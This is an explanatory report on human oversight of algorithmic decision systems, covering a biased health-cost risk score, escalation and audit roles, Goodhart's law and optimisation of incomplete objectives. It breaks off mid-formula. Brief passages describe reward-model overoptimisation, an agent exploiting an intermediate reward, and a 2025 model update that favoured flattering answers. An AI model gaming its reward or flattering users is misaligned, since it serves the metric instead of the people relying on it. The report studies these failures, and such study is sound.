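# Human oversight of algorithmic decision systems inside organisations: audits, escalation and staff challenge

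## What these systems decide, and how an organisation can check them

Organisations now use software to rank people, score cases and suggest what staff should do next. For example, a recruiter may receive a shortlist, a credit officer a risk score, and a benefits clerk a draft ruling to sign. A *decision system* is any software that makes, ranks or recommends decisions in an organisation's work. It may use fixed rules, statistics or machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from past examples. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's institutions, is equally broad, covering even systems with no artificial intelligence.

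Human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, means monitoring such a system and intervening when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that someone has to assign this work deliberately. They judge oversight by whether harms become rarer and milder, a stricter test than whether a person was present.

*The autonomy paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026) cites OECD figures showing that 8.7% of firms used AI in 2023 and 20.2% in 2025, in the countries with data. These figures count any use of AI, so they are only a rough guide to the spread of decision systems. Adoption is much higher in American hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% used AI in 2025 and that 59% used it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care. About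 77% used generative AI, which includes large language models (programs that produce text), up from 32% a year earlier. Its most common use is writing up consultations. But 54% of hospitals also reported using AI for clinical decision support, which can use a language model or an older predictive method.

### One score, from purpose to retraining

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a commercial risk score that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million Americans a year. The researchers had access to the score's inputs, its outputs and what happened to the patients afterwards, which outsiders rarely get.

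The care programme offers dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments to people with complex needs. Places are scarce, so the health system wants to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Medical records don't show this benefit, because it is the difference between a patient's year with the programme and the same year without it. Health systems therefore assume that the sickest patients will benefit most, which replaces a hard question about cause and effect with a prediction of how sick each patient will be. Nurses and programme managers are best placed to doubt that assumption, because they meet very ill patients for whom another phone call changes nothing.

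The developers then need something to predict. Health has no single measure, whereas insurance claims record spending to the dollar. This score's developers chose a patient's total medical costs over the coming year. Cost is a *proxy* here, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the organisation cares about. It is also the system's *objective*, the quantity that developers build or train a system to raise or predict. Illness that never produces a bill is an *unmeasured value*, something the organisation cares about that is not part of the objective.

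Other organisations have chosen other proxies. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* describes the US veterans' health service's Care Assessment Need score, which predicts hospitalisation and death. That choice may also have problems, as an early analysis suggests that the one-year mortality predictions identify too few of the Black veterans at high risk. Anyone could notice a fault in the choice of proxy by comparing what a score predicts with the programme's purpose. This requires no statistics, but someone on the purchasing committee has to ask what the score predicts.

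The developers then train the model on past claims, using age and sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs from one year to predict total costs in the next. The trained model computes a score, *R*, from last year's claims, *X*. Data scientists can catch missing or miscoded records in *X*, and they can test the score on patients they held back from training by comparing *R* with this year's cost, *C*. The test does not include this year's health need, *H*, so a score can predict cost well and still be a poor guide to need.

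A score only ranks cases, so someone has to set the cut-offs. In the health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for enrolment in the programme. For those above the 55th, the system sent the primary care doctor background on the patient and a prompt to consider the programme. Cut-offs can depend on staffing as well as medicine. *Pharmacoinformatics-enabled Interventions Improved Care Coordination and Identified Pharmacy-Related Safety Issues* describes a programme for older Americans whose cut-off took account of patients' risk, their likely benefit and how many people the care managers could handle. The managers who set a cut-off know if it changed because two nurses left, but an analyst who opens the data a year later may not.

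Most people who speak of a human in charge are thinking of the doctor's screening step. A doctor may know things that claims data leave out, such as that a patient skips appointments because she looks after her father. But doctors are prompted to consider only patients above the 55th percentile, so more than half the patients on the list are excluded before a doctor considers them. Doctors can also misjudge how far to trust the score. They may show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should raise doubt, or *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement.

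A year later, the health system can see outcomes in bills, hospital stays and laboratory results. Care managers will have noticed patients who never needed their help, but they will not have met the patients the score excluded. The health system still has those patients' bills, but it cannot know how they would have fared with a nurse. This is a form of the *selective labels* problem, in which an organisation sees outcomes only for the cases it decided one way. Hiring is a clearer example, because an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

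Finally, the developers refit the model to newer data, which the earlier decisions have affected. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care programmes increase spending on primary care and help at home, so a model retrained on later costs would learn partly from who had already been given a place. To detect a fault at this stage, someone has to run the same patients through the old and new versions and compare the rankings.

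### Errors in a case and faults in the objective

Suppose a doctor meets a patient who plainly needs help but has a low score. The score predicts cost, and the prediction may be wrong, perhaps because she changed insurer and half of last year's claims went missing. The doctor can resolve that problem by asking for a place for her on the programme. Or perhaps the prediction is right, and she will cost little because she has no way of getting to the clinic. Then every patient like her also gets a low score, including those whose doctors receive no prompt.

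A clinician seeing individual patients cannot tell a stray error from a wrong objective. Telling them apart requires a count over many patients, using a measure of need that does not depend on spending. Gaube and colleagues make the general point that some warning signs "emerge only at aggregate levels".

The patient score had the second problem, a wrong objective. At equal scores, Black patients were sicker than White patients because health systems had spent less on them for the same degree of illness. Doctors were already screening patients, but Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the doctors' choices corrected only a small part of the bias, far less than training the model on a different outcome would have. More diligent case review is therefore a poor remedy for a wrong objective. Changing the objective, however, would not find the missing claims. The EDPS warns organisations against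 using human review to justify running a defective system, because defects are often subtle and reviewers are short of time.

A system's objective can also shift after launch. *Priority drift* is a change over time in what a system favours when it is given the same cases. For example, an identical patient file might rank near the top in January and in the middle in June. On a dashboard, this can look like *data drift*, which is a change over time in the cases a system receives. If a hospital takes over a clinic with older patients, its average score will climb, although any given patient would score the same as before.

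Organisations sometimes deliberately change how a system ranks people. *Active Redesign of a Medicaid Care Management Strategy* describes a North Carolina programme for people on public insurance that began with a points system based on high cost, chronic illness and past hospital visits, among other things. In 2011 it added a measure of above-expected costs from preventable hospital visits, and in 2013 it added predicted risks of hospitalisation and of problems with medicines. Local care teams worked from priority lists that the programme refreshed each quarter, and a patient's place on them could change even if her health did not. A software supplier's update can also reorder a hospital's list without anyone at the hospital choosing the change.

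### How a doubt travels

An *override* is a staff decision that departs from the system's recommendation in one case. It corrects that case and, if the person records a reason, leaves evidence for others. An *escalation path* is the set route for taking a doubt about a system to someone with the power to act on it. A *challenge mechanism* is a procedure for contesting an output, or the system itself, that obliges someone to answer. An *audit* is a documented examination of a system against stated criteria by people who did not build it.

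Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, where people retrain or redesign the system, and compliance oversight, where someone enforces legal and contractual duties. People at one level alert another when they meet a risk they cannot deal with themselves. In their radiology example, software marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist sees that it has marked the wrong thing, corrects that patient's report, and tells colleagues that this keeps happening. A clinical safety officer, who watches trends across many scans, reviews the pattern and its possible effects on patients. A governance committee can then restrict the software to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the supplier.

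Information can get lost at each handover. If the radiologist corrects the report without giving a reason, the safety officer learns only that somebody disagreed. If the officer has no right to a reply, the committee can leave the matter until next quarter. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they wrote down the roles and found a risk that two designated overseers would each rely on the other.

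Auditors do not have to wait for a complaint, so they can examine cases that nobody contested, such as the patients below the 55th percentile. The organisation should also use their findings to set a new objective, change the threshold, or tell staff which kind of patient the score is least reliable for.

### Reviewing cases, watching for exceptions, setting the objective

Writers on oversight commonly distinguish three human roles, and datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal, gives an example of each. A *human in the loop* reviews every case, as when software drafts a ruling on a benefits claim and an official checks and signs it. A *human on the loop* supervises a system that acts by itself, and steps in only in exceptional cases, as when a bank's software blocks suspicious payments and an analyst can release them. A *human in command* controls the system's objective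 and limits. In an agency that uses AI to decide which premises to inspect first, managers decide what the ranking is for, how much risk they accept and when to switch the system off.

Reviewing every case is the surest way to catch errors in individual cases, but also the most expensive. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines use the same three terms, and *Human Agency and Oversight* quotes their statement that intervention in every decision is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Supervision by exception costs less, but it depends on what triggers an alert, and a system that is wrong without registering any uncertainty triggers none. Only people in command can replace a wrong objective, but they are furthest from the patients and so rely on what reviewers and auditors report to them.

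Most real arrangements mix the three. With the patient score, patients in the top 3% qualify automatically, doctors consider those in the band below, and someone at the supplier decided long ago that the score would predict cost. Holding one of these positions does not guarantee influence. As datos.gob.es points out, a reviewer who does not understand the system, or has no authority to intervene, supervises in form only.

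### Builders, validators and internal audit

Banks have a settled division of labour for building and checking models. US supervisors issued guidance on it in 2011, and in April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced that with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Developers build and test a model. The staff who use it contribute knowledge of the business and question results that surprise them. Validators examine the reasoning behind the design, compare outputs with what later happened, and check whether the model still performs as conditions change. Internal audit assesses whether this checking is rigorous and whether people follow the bank's own policies, without repeating the other groups' work.

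The guidance says critical review should run through all of this, and calls it *effective challenge*. Reviewers need the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get the model changed. The last condition is the most demanding, because an expert who can only report problems does not meet it. For the patient score, a validator would ask why a measure of need predicts cost, and would compare scores with actual illness. An internal auditor would check whether anybody had done so and what happened to the findings. The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate products they buy, even if the supplier refuses to hand over its code.

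The guidance is not binding, and the agencies wrote it mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes simple rule-based software. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) as too new and fast-changing, although banks must still decide on suitable controls for them.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 74% of US hospitals using predictive AI held more than one body accountable for evaluating it, most often a dedicated committee (66%) or department heads (60%). They compare this to the "three lines of defense" in finance: front-line operations, risk management and internal audit. The comparison somewhat overstates the hospitals' oversight. The published results list committees, department heads, executives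 and IT staff but no internal auditors, and several bodies can share a task without any being independent of the people who chose the software.

Of these hospitals, 82% said they checked at least some models for accuracy, 74% for bias, and 79% said they evaluated or monitored them after launch. Fewer said they did so for all or most of their models (71%, 57% and 58% respectively). The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that hospitals were less likely to evaluate models for outpatient follow-up, the kind discussed in this section, than models for clinical care.

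## Why optimising a measured signal can damage what is not measured

The patient risk score was a poor guide to need from the start because its developers chose to predict cost. Other proxies are good guides at first but get worse because an organisation relies on them. Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have identified several ways this can happen, and some conditions under which it does little harm.

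### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the measures the banks had chosen seemed to be the worst affected. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney that year that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. In his own account, reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

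The Bank of England's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* documents a breakdown of this kind. After a 1971 reform of banking competition and credit, companies' holdings of broad money kept growing faster than the Bank's equations predicted, while narrow money mostly stayed close to forecast. The Bank attributed the gap to changes in how the deposit banks behaved. Goodhart adds that authorities who set a target often want to show they have met it, so they may not intervene when they see somebody manipulating the figure.

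Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, studied how governments evaluate social programmes. He argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to track. One of his examples was an employment office that rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. Every placement could be genuine, so an auditor who checked only the accuracy of the count would find nothing wrong.

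### Four mechanisms

Goodhart's remark covers several failures, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into four types. It uses *G* for the true goal and *M* for the metric, and considers a decision-maker who accepts only options whose *M* reaches some threshold.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the metric is the goal plus random error, so selecting for high values of *M* also selects for lucky errors. Suppose an employer tests a thousand applicants, and their scores vary as much through luck as through ability, with both normally distributed. An applicant who scores 20 points above average will, on average, be only 10 points above average in ability. This happens with any inexact metric, but the employer can predict it and discount the scores, and the top scorer still has the highest expected ability. *Embedded Agency* (2019), whose example is a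 basketball team that drafts players on height alone, treats this as apparently the easiest form to overcome.

The harm from random error depends on how large the rare errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find only a very weak effect when errors are normally distributed. The effect can be strong when errors have a heavy tail, meaning that enormous ones occasionally occur. If that tail is heavier than the goal's, a higher *M* goes with a lower *G* among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier. In a fraud team's data, a lost decimal point can turn a £400.00 claim into one for £40,000. With enough such errors, investigators who open the ten highest-scoring files will mostly find typing mistakes.

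*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure to values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A call centre may notice that staff whose calls last five minutes solve more problems in a day than those whose calls last ten. If it then promotes the people with the shortest calls, it may promote people who hang up on customers. The original data contained hardly any forty-second calls, so the call centre could not have learned from it what such calls mean. *Embedded Agency* points out that this failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because it involves a sharp change in behaviour.

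*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the metric and so breaks its link with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a hypothetical example from language model training. Longer answers may be better on average, because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. A helpdesk manager makes the same mistake by ordering staff to write longer replies because customers rate long replies highly.

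*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. Job applicants who learn that software screens for certain keywords can paste the advertisement's wording into their CVs. Manheim and Garrabrant also repeat the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

These four problems often occur together, but they need different responses. More accurate measurement helps with random error but not with a pasted CV. To discover its mistake, which no amount of past data would reveal, the helpdesk could ask half its staff to write longer replies and compare the results.

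### When tasks compete for a person's effort

Economists had already studied people whose pay depends on a metric. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides effort between several tasks. One of its main examples is teaching, where exams can measure basic skills but are poor at measuring curiosity or creative thinking.

Write *t*₁ for the teacher's effort on basic skills and *t*₂ for effort on higher-order thinking. The school gets a benefit *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂), and the effort costs the teacher *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The school observes only *x* = *t*₁ + *ε*, where *ε* is random error with variance *σ*². It pays a wage *w* = *αx* + *β*, in which *β* is fixed pay and *α* is the bonus for each unit of measured performance. A noisy bonus makes income uncertain, and *r* stands for how much the teacher dislikes that. The teacher chooses whatever efforts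 suit the teacher best, and the school sets *α* knowing this. If the teacher does some of both tasks, the best bonus is

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − (*C*₁₂)²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it, and *C*₁₂ is the rate at which each becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of the other. When *C*₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete, so each extra unit of effort on basic skills displaces *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units of effort on the other task. The formula subtracts the value of that lost effort from the bonus.

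Suppose the exam is a perfect measure, so that *σ*² is zero, and let *B*₁ be 10 and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ be 0.5. If *B*₂ is 8, the best bonus is 6. If *B*₂ is 20, the best bonus is zero, even though the school wants better exam results and can measure them exactly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give a starker example, in which a homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The builder cares only about total effort, not how it is divided between tasks, and will willingly do a certain amount for a fixed fee. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder is not averse to risk.

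That result depends on people being willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as their employer asks, as many nurses and teachers do. A ranking program isn't motivated by goodwill, so the model applies more directly to the staff around a decision system than to the software. If a hospital pays care managers for each patient they enrol from the top of the list, they have less reason to spend an hour arguing for somebody lower down.

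Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence about how firms pay people that is consistent with the model but does not rule out other explanations. Electronics companies were more likely to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents where they found individual sales hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and so kept most of what an extra sale brought in, while managers of company-owned branches typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit.

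### Optimising an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) puts a machine in the employee's place. People care about *L* attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point a gain in one means a loss in another. The machine raises its score on the objective step by step, getting as close as it can to the highest achievable value.

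Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, so the process would not have settled.

This may be tolerable if the minimum is not very low. The second theorem gives the conditions for a guaranteed loss. The main one is that, for any level of overall value, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If at least one omitted attribute can also fall far enough, completely optimising any incomplete objective eventually brings overall value to or below that level, however low it is. Diminishing returns are a typical reason,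 since each extra hour of viewing adds less value while each further loss of something else hurts more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. Overall value is the sum of all four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose none can fall below zero and the service starts with 2 each of revenue and quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. Optimisation can at first raise the total, which could reach 20 with 5 of each. If it continues until revenue and quality can rise no further, they reach about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and the total drops to about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

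The theorem describes what happens in the long run, so it can't be used to locate the turning point at which further optimisation starts to do harm. A hospital that ranks patients using last year's claims and refits the model occasionally may stop well before that point. A video service could more easily reach it if the service adjusts to clicks every hour and video creators adjust to its ranking.

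### Three options

Even a single choice can go wrong in this way. Suppose a system must pick one of these options, and the organisation cares equally about the measured and unmeasured values.

| Option | Measured value | Unmeasured value | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 9 | −4 | 5 |

If only A and B exist, the system selects B because its measured value is higher, and the organisation loses 1 compared with A. Once C becomes available, the system selects C and the loss is 5. The objective and the ranking of A and B are the same in both cases, so there is no priority drift to find. A dashboard would show an improvement, because the measured value of the chosen option rises from 7 to 9.

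The trade-off also gets worse. Moving from A to B gains 2 units of measured value and loses 3 of unmeasured value, whereas moving from B to C gains another 2 and loses 6. An analyst who had seen only A and B would therefore underestimate the damage from moving to C. C might be a new supplier's product, or a video by someone who has worked out what the ranking rewards. It might also have existed all along but been out of the system's reach until a developer let it search more widely.

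### Remedies, and where they fail

The obvious remedy is to add metrics. Suppose a second metric captures a share *w* of the unmeasured value. The scores are then 5 + 5*w* for A, 7 + 2*w* for B and 9 − 4*w* for C. C still wins if *w* is below a third, B wins between a third and two-thirds, and A wins above that. A crude second metric that captures half of the unmeasured value would therefore cut the loss from 5 to 1. But errors in the metric matter more when they favour the wrong option. Even if it measured everything else correctly, overstating C's unmeasured value by more than 5 would make C win again.

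Even after metrics are added, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem still applies as long as something people value is left out. Some added metrics make matters worse. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can collect a large reward at its final goal, after which it spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If the objective gives even a small reward for an intermediate step, the agent can score higher on average by staying at that step permanently. Similarly, an employment office that counts interviews as partial successes could keep arranging them for people who never get a job.

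Constraints rule options out instead of trading them off. A rule that unmeasured value must not be negative removes C and leaves a loss of 1. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites work on online marketplaces that ranks objectives in a hierarchy, so that the platform cannot sacrifice recommendation quality for revenue. However, a system tends to push right up to the limit a constraint sets. An option D worth (8, 0) would pass the same rule and beat B, raising the loss to 2. Somebody also has to measure the otherwise unmeasured value well enough to enforce the rule.

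Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the strictest version, in which the machine must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain on a suitably chosen objective is then a real gain. They concede that this is hard to achieve because the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and largely unknown.

Developers of recommender systems, which choose what people see online, can ask users directly how satisfied they are. Clicks and views over-represent quick, emotional reactions, according to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026). *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) concludes from earlier research that questionnaires represent satisfaction more accurately than behaviour does, but that the answers are sparse. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a method for ranking short videos that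 estimates how unreliable the behavioural signals are. Checked against questionnaire answers, its rankings matched users' satisfaction better than rankings optimised for the behavioural signals alone.

The main practical problem is getting people to answer surveys. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a working news recommender whose team kept its weekly surveys short by asking only one question on each topic. Very few readers responded, and the team began to consider paying them. Those who do respond may differ from those who don't. Developers can predict the missing answers from clicks, but they are then relying again on the proxy they were trying to avoid.

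Lighter forms of feedback, such as comments and approval of answers, are easier to collect but also easier to misread. Facebook learned after its 2018 ranking change that people comment on posts that anger them, and OpenAI learned after an April 2025 update that people approve of answers that flatter them. Even an honest and complete survey of users leaves out other people the system affects, so it would not measure community well-being in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example.

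Another approach is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals of this kind in its survey of work on flawed objectives. In the example, the organisation could choose at random among options with a measured value of at least 5. The average true total would be 8, a loss of 2 instead of 5. But if C's unmeasured value had been 4, C would have been the best option, as the metric indicated, with a total of 13. Choosing at random would then have averaged 10.7, a loss of 2.3. Whether to optimise less therefore depends on how well the metric tracks true value among the highest-scoring options, which the organisation cannot learn from the metric alone.

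A limit on speed is more promising, at least in theory. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let people revise the objective at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. They prove that overall value rises at each step if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough between reviews. This guarantee lasts until the attributes competing for the last place in the objective matter equally. Without the condition about waste, the machine could destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The reviewers must also know which attributes currently matter most, and a committee that meets every quarter is unlikely to know this for a ranking that changes every hour.

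The remaining remedy is human discretion. A member of staff who can see both values will replace C with A and recover the full 5. If the software shows only its top two options, B and C, staff can do no better than B. Discretion also doesn't help much if the reviewer's bonus depends on measured value, because every correction then reduces the bonus. For conflicts like this, Holmstrom and Milgrom propose splitting the work so that one job contains the tasks that are easiest to measure and another contains the rest. A hospital could reward one team for prompt enrolment and pay a second team a fixed salary to look for patients the score missed.

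### The case for keeping a simple metric

If A and B are the only options, choosing at random averages 9.5, while choosing by the metric gets 9. This example makes simple metrics look worse than they usually are, because it leaves out the bad options that a metric is good for ruling out. If we add E, worth (2, 1), and F, worth (1, 3), a random choice among the four averages 6.5, while choosing by the metric still gets 9. A better method could gain the organisation at most 1 more, which may be less than the cost of measuring anything else.

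El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result for normal errors supports the same conclusion, since a metric with modest errors remains a useful guide even among the highest scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to errors that are not independent of the goal. This extension matters in organisations because the people disadvantaged by a score often have something in common, as the Black patients with low medical bills did.

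In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best bonus rises if work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, because *C*₁₂ is then negative. For example, a teacher may find it easier to get pupils to argue about a book if they can already read fluently. With *B*₁ at 10, *B*₂ at 8 and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ at −0.5, the best bonus is 14 instead of 6.

A single metric is also easier to challenge, because staff can compare it directly with what the organisation wants. This is much harder with a weighted blend of a dozen measures, where changing one weight can alter who gets help without anyone outside the development team noticing. So there is a good case for keeping a simple metric when the options stay within a familiar range, the unmeasured value cannot fall very far, and few people gain by gaming the number. The case weakens when something like C could appear, and a manager who sees only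 measured values will not know when it has.

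## When a reviewer should disagree with a system, and when they will

Staff who can see what a metric leaves out can sometimes correct a bad recommendation by overriding it, but they also override good ones. Whether review helps depends on how the corrections compare with the mistakes, and on whether reviewers act on what they believe, since their employer may give them reasons not to.

### Errors corrected and errors added

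Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to offer a patient a place on a care programme, and assume for now that both kinds of mistake cost the same. The system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer overrides a share *h* of its wrong outputs and a share *f* of its right ones. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always corrects it, and overriding a right one always introduces an error. Out of *N* cases, the reviewer corrects *N*·*e*·*h* errors and adds *N*·(1 − *e*)·*f*, so review reduces errors only if

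*e*·*h* > (1 − *e*)·*f*.

The table applies this to 1,000 cases and a reviewer who overrides 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones.

| | System wrong in 8% of cases | System wrong in 4% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 80 | 40 |
| Errors corrected | 48 | 24 |
| Errors added | 46 | 48 |
| Errors after review | 78 | 64 |

With the first system, the organisation pays someone to check 1,000 cases and ends up with two fewer errors. If the supplier then halves the error rate and the reviewer carries on as before, review raises the number of errors from 40 to 64. Catching more errors would not be enough, because even a reviewer who caught all 40 would add 48 by overriding 5% of the correct outputs. Rearranging the condition shows that this reviewer helps only while the system's error rate is above *f*/(*h* + *f*), or about 7.7%. She would have to override fewer than 2.5% of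 the better system's correct outputs to be useful.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, apply the same accounting to AI models that override a majority vote on maths problems. They report corrections and new errors separately because the net figure doesn't show how an improvement was made. When five of eight computer programs had to agree before replacing an answer, accuracy rose by 2.15 percentage points, but the programs replaced 0.67 right answers per 100 with wrong ones. When six had to agree, accuracy rose by 2.59 points and they replaced no right answers with wrong ones.

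*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) proposes that someone who disagrees with a system on a single case should keep their own answer only if their confidence in it exceeds the system's chance of being right. This rule assumes that the two judgements are independent. A reviewer who is 94% sure should override a system that is right 92% of the time and defer to one that is right 96% of the time. The reviewer in the table did harm because she kept her old standard for disagreeing after the system improved.

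A reviewer who disagrees with a system at the wrong times may never find out. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine can fail to learn whether it is better than they are. One reason is the selective labels problem. For example, a doctor who rejects a recommendation to take a biopsy never gets the result that would have shown whether the recommendation was right.

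In principle, a person who combined their own information perfectly with the system's would always add something. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that this fails when people treat the system's information as independent of their own although the two overlap. Beyond some level of accuracy, the system then does better alone than with a person's help. If the overlap is severe, this happens as soon as the system is better than the person. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gives an example from lie detection, where people who saw the predictions of a 90%-accurate model were right only 76% of the time.

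The count also treats each case as separate, which is wrong when one decision affects the next. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, consider an algorithm whose first step helps only if staff also take the second. A doctor might start a new treatment on the algorithm's advice and then revert to an old habit at the follow-up. In one version of the example, current practice is worth 0.50 and the algorithm's full plan 0.55, but staff who follow each step half the time get 0.275. They would have to follow the advice more than 95% of the time to improve on current practice.

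### When mistakes differ in cost

Suppose that missing a patient who needs a place does ten times as much harm as giving a place to someone who does not need it. The reviewer of the better system still corrects 24 errors and adds 48. If all her overrides turn a no into a yes, the corrections prevent 240 units of harm and the new errors add 48. If they all turn a yes into a no, the corrections prevent 24 units and the new errors add 480. An organisation could therefore let staff add patients freely but ask for a second opinion before they remove one.

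The standard for a single case changes too. Offering a place is worthwhile whenever the patient has more than a one in eleven chance (about 9%) of needing it. Most of a good reviewer's overrides could then prove unnecessary, so a manager who judged her by the share that proved necessary would discourage overrides worth making.

### Sending only some cases to a reviewer

The condition also applies to any group of cases within the caseload. Suppose the better system marks 100 of its 1,000 cases as doubtful, and these contain 20 of its 40 errors. If the same reviewer sees only these cases, she corrects 12 errors and adds 4, which leaves 32 errors in total instead of the 64 left when she reviews every case. In the other 900 cases she would have corrected 12 errors and added 44. However, nobody reviews the 20 errors in those 900 cases.

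This assumes that the reviewer is as good at doubtful cases as at the rest. Often she is not, because the same cases are hard for both people and software, as with a blurred scan. The organisation should therefore refer the cases that a person judges better than the system does, which are not necessarily those where the system's confidence is lowest.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) divides the value of a referral scheme into two parts. The first is what the scheme would achieve if people followed every recommendation and, where there was none, decided as they do without help. The second is the gain or loss when people depart from that pattern. A designer can estimate the first part from past decisions if the right answers are known, but the second depends on how people respond to the new scheme.

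In an online experiment, 1,083 people decided whether to hire each of 25 fictional applicants. Participants saw the role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. Either piece of information, used perfectly by itself, gave the right answer 76% of the time. Participants without recommendations were right in 69.5% of cases, and those with recommendations from an algorithm designed to be as accurate as possible by itself were right in 76.2%. Participants were right in 78.8% of cases with a triage version, which gave no recommendation for two of the five personality types.

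The best result, 81.6%, came from an algorithm that always gave a recommendation. Participants knew that every engineering applicant was good, so the researchers ignored engineers and chose the recommendations that worked best for the other roles. The algorithm therefore advised against some good engineers, and participants often overrode it. They departed from its advice in 25.6% of cases, compared with 19.7% for the most accurate algorithm. A high override rate can therefore be a sign that a system complements its users. However, few employers know exactly where their reviewers have better information, as the researchers did, or have a chart showing how role and personality determine ability, as the participants did.

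### When the recommendation becomes the default

So far the reviewer has acted on her own judgement. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a reviewer who has a reason not to. She chooses between a safe option, such as ordering a medical test, and a risky one, such as skipping it. Playing safe needlessly costs *c*₁, and taking a risk that goes badly costs *c*₂. Someone who cared only about these costs would take the risk if the chance of a bad outcome were no higher than

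*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

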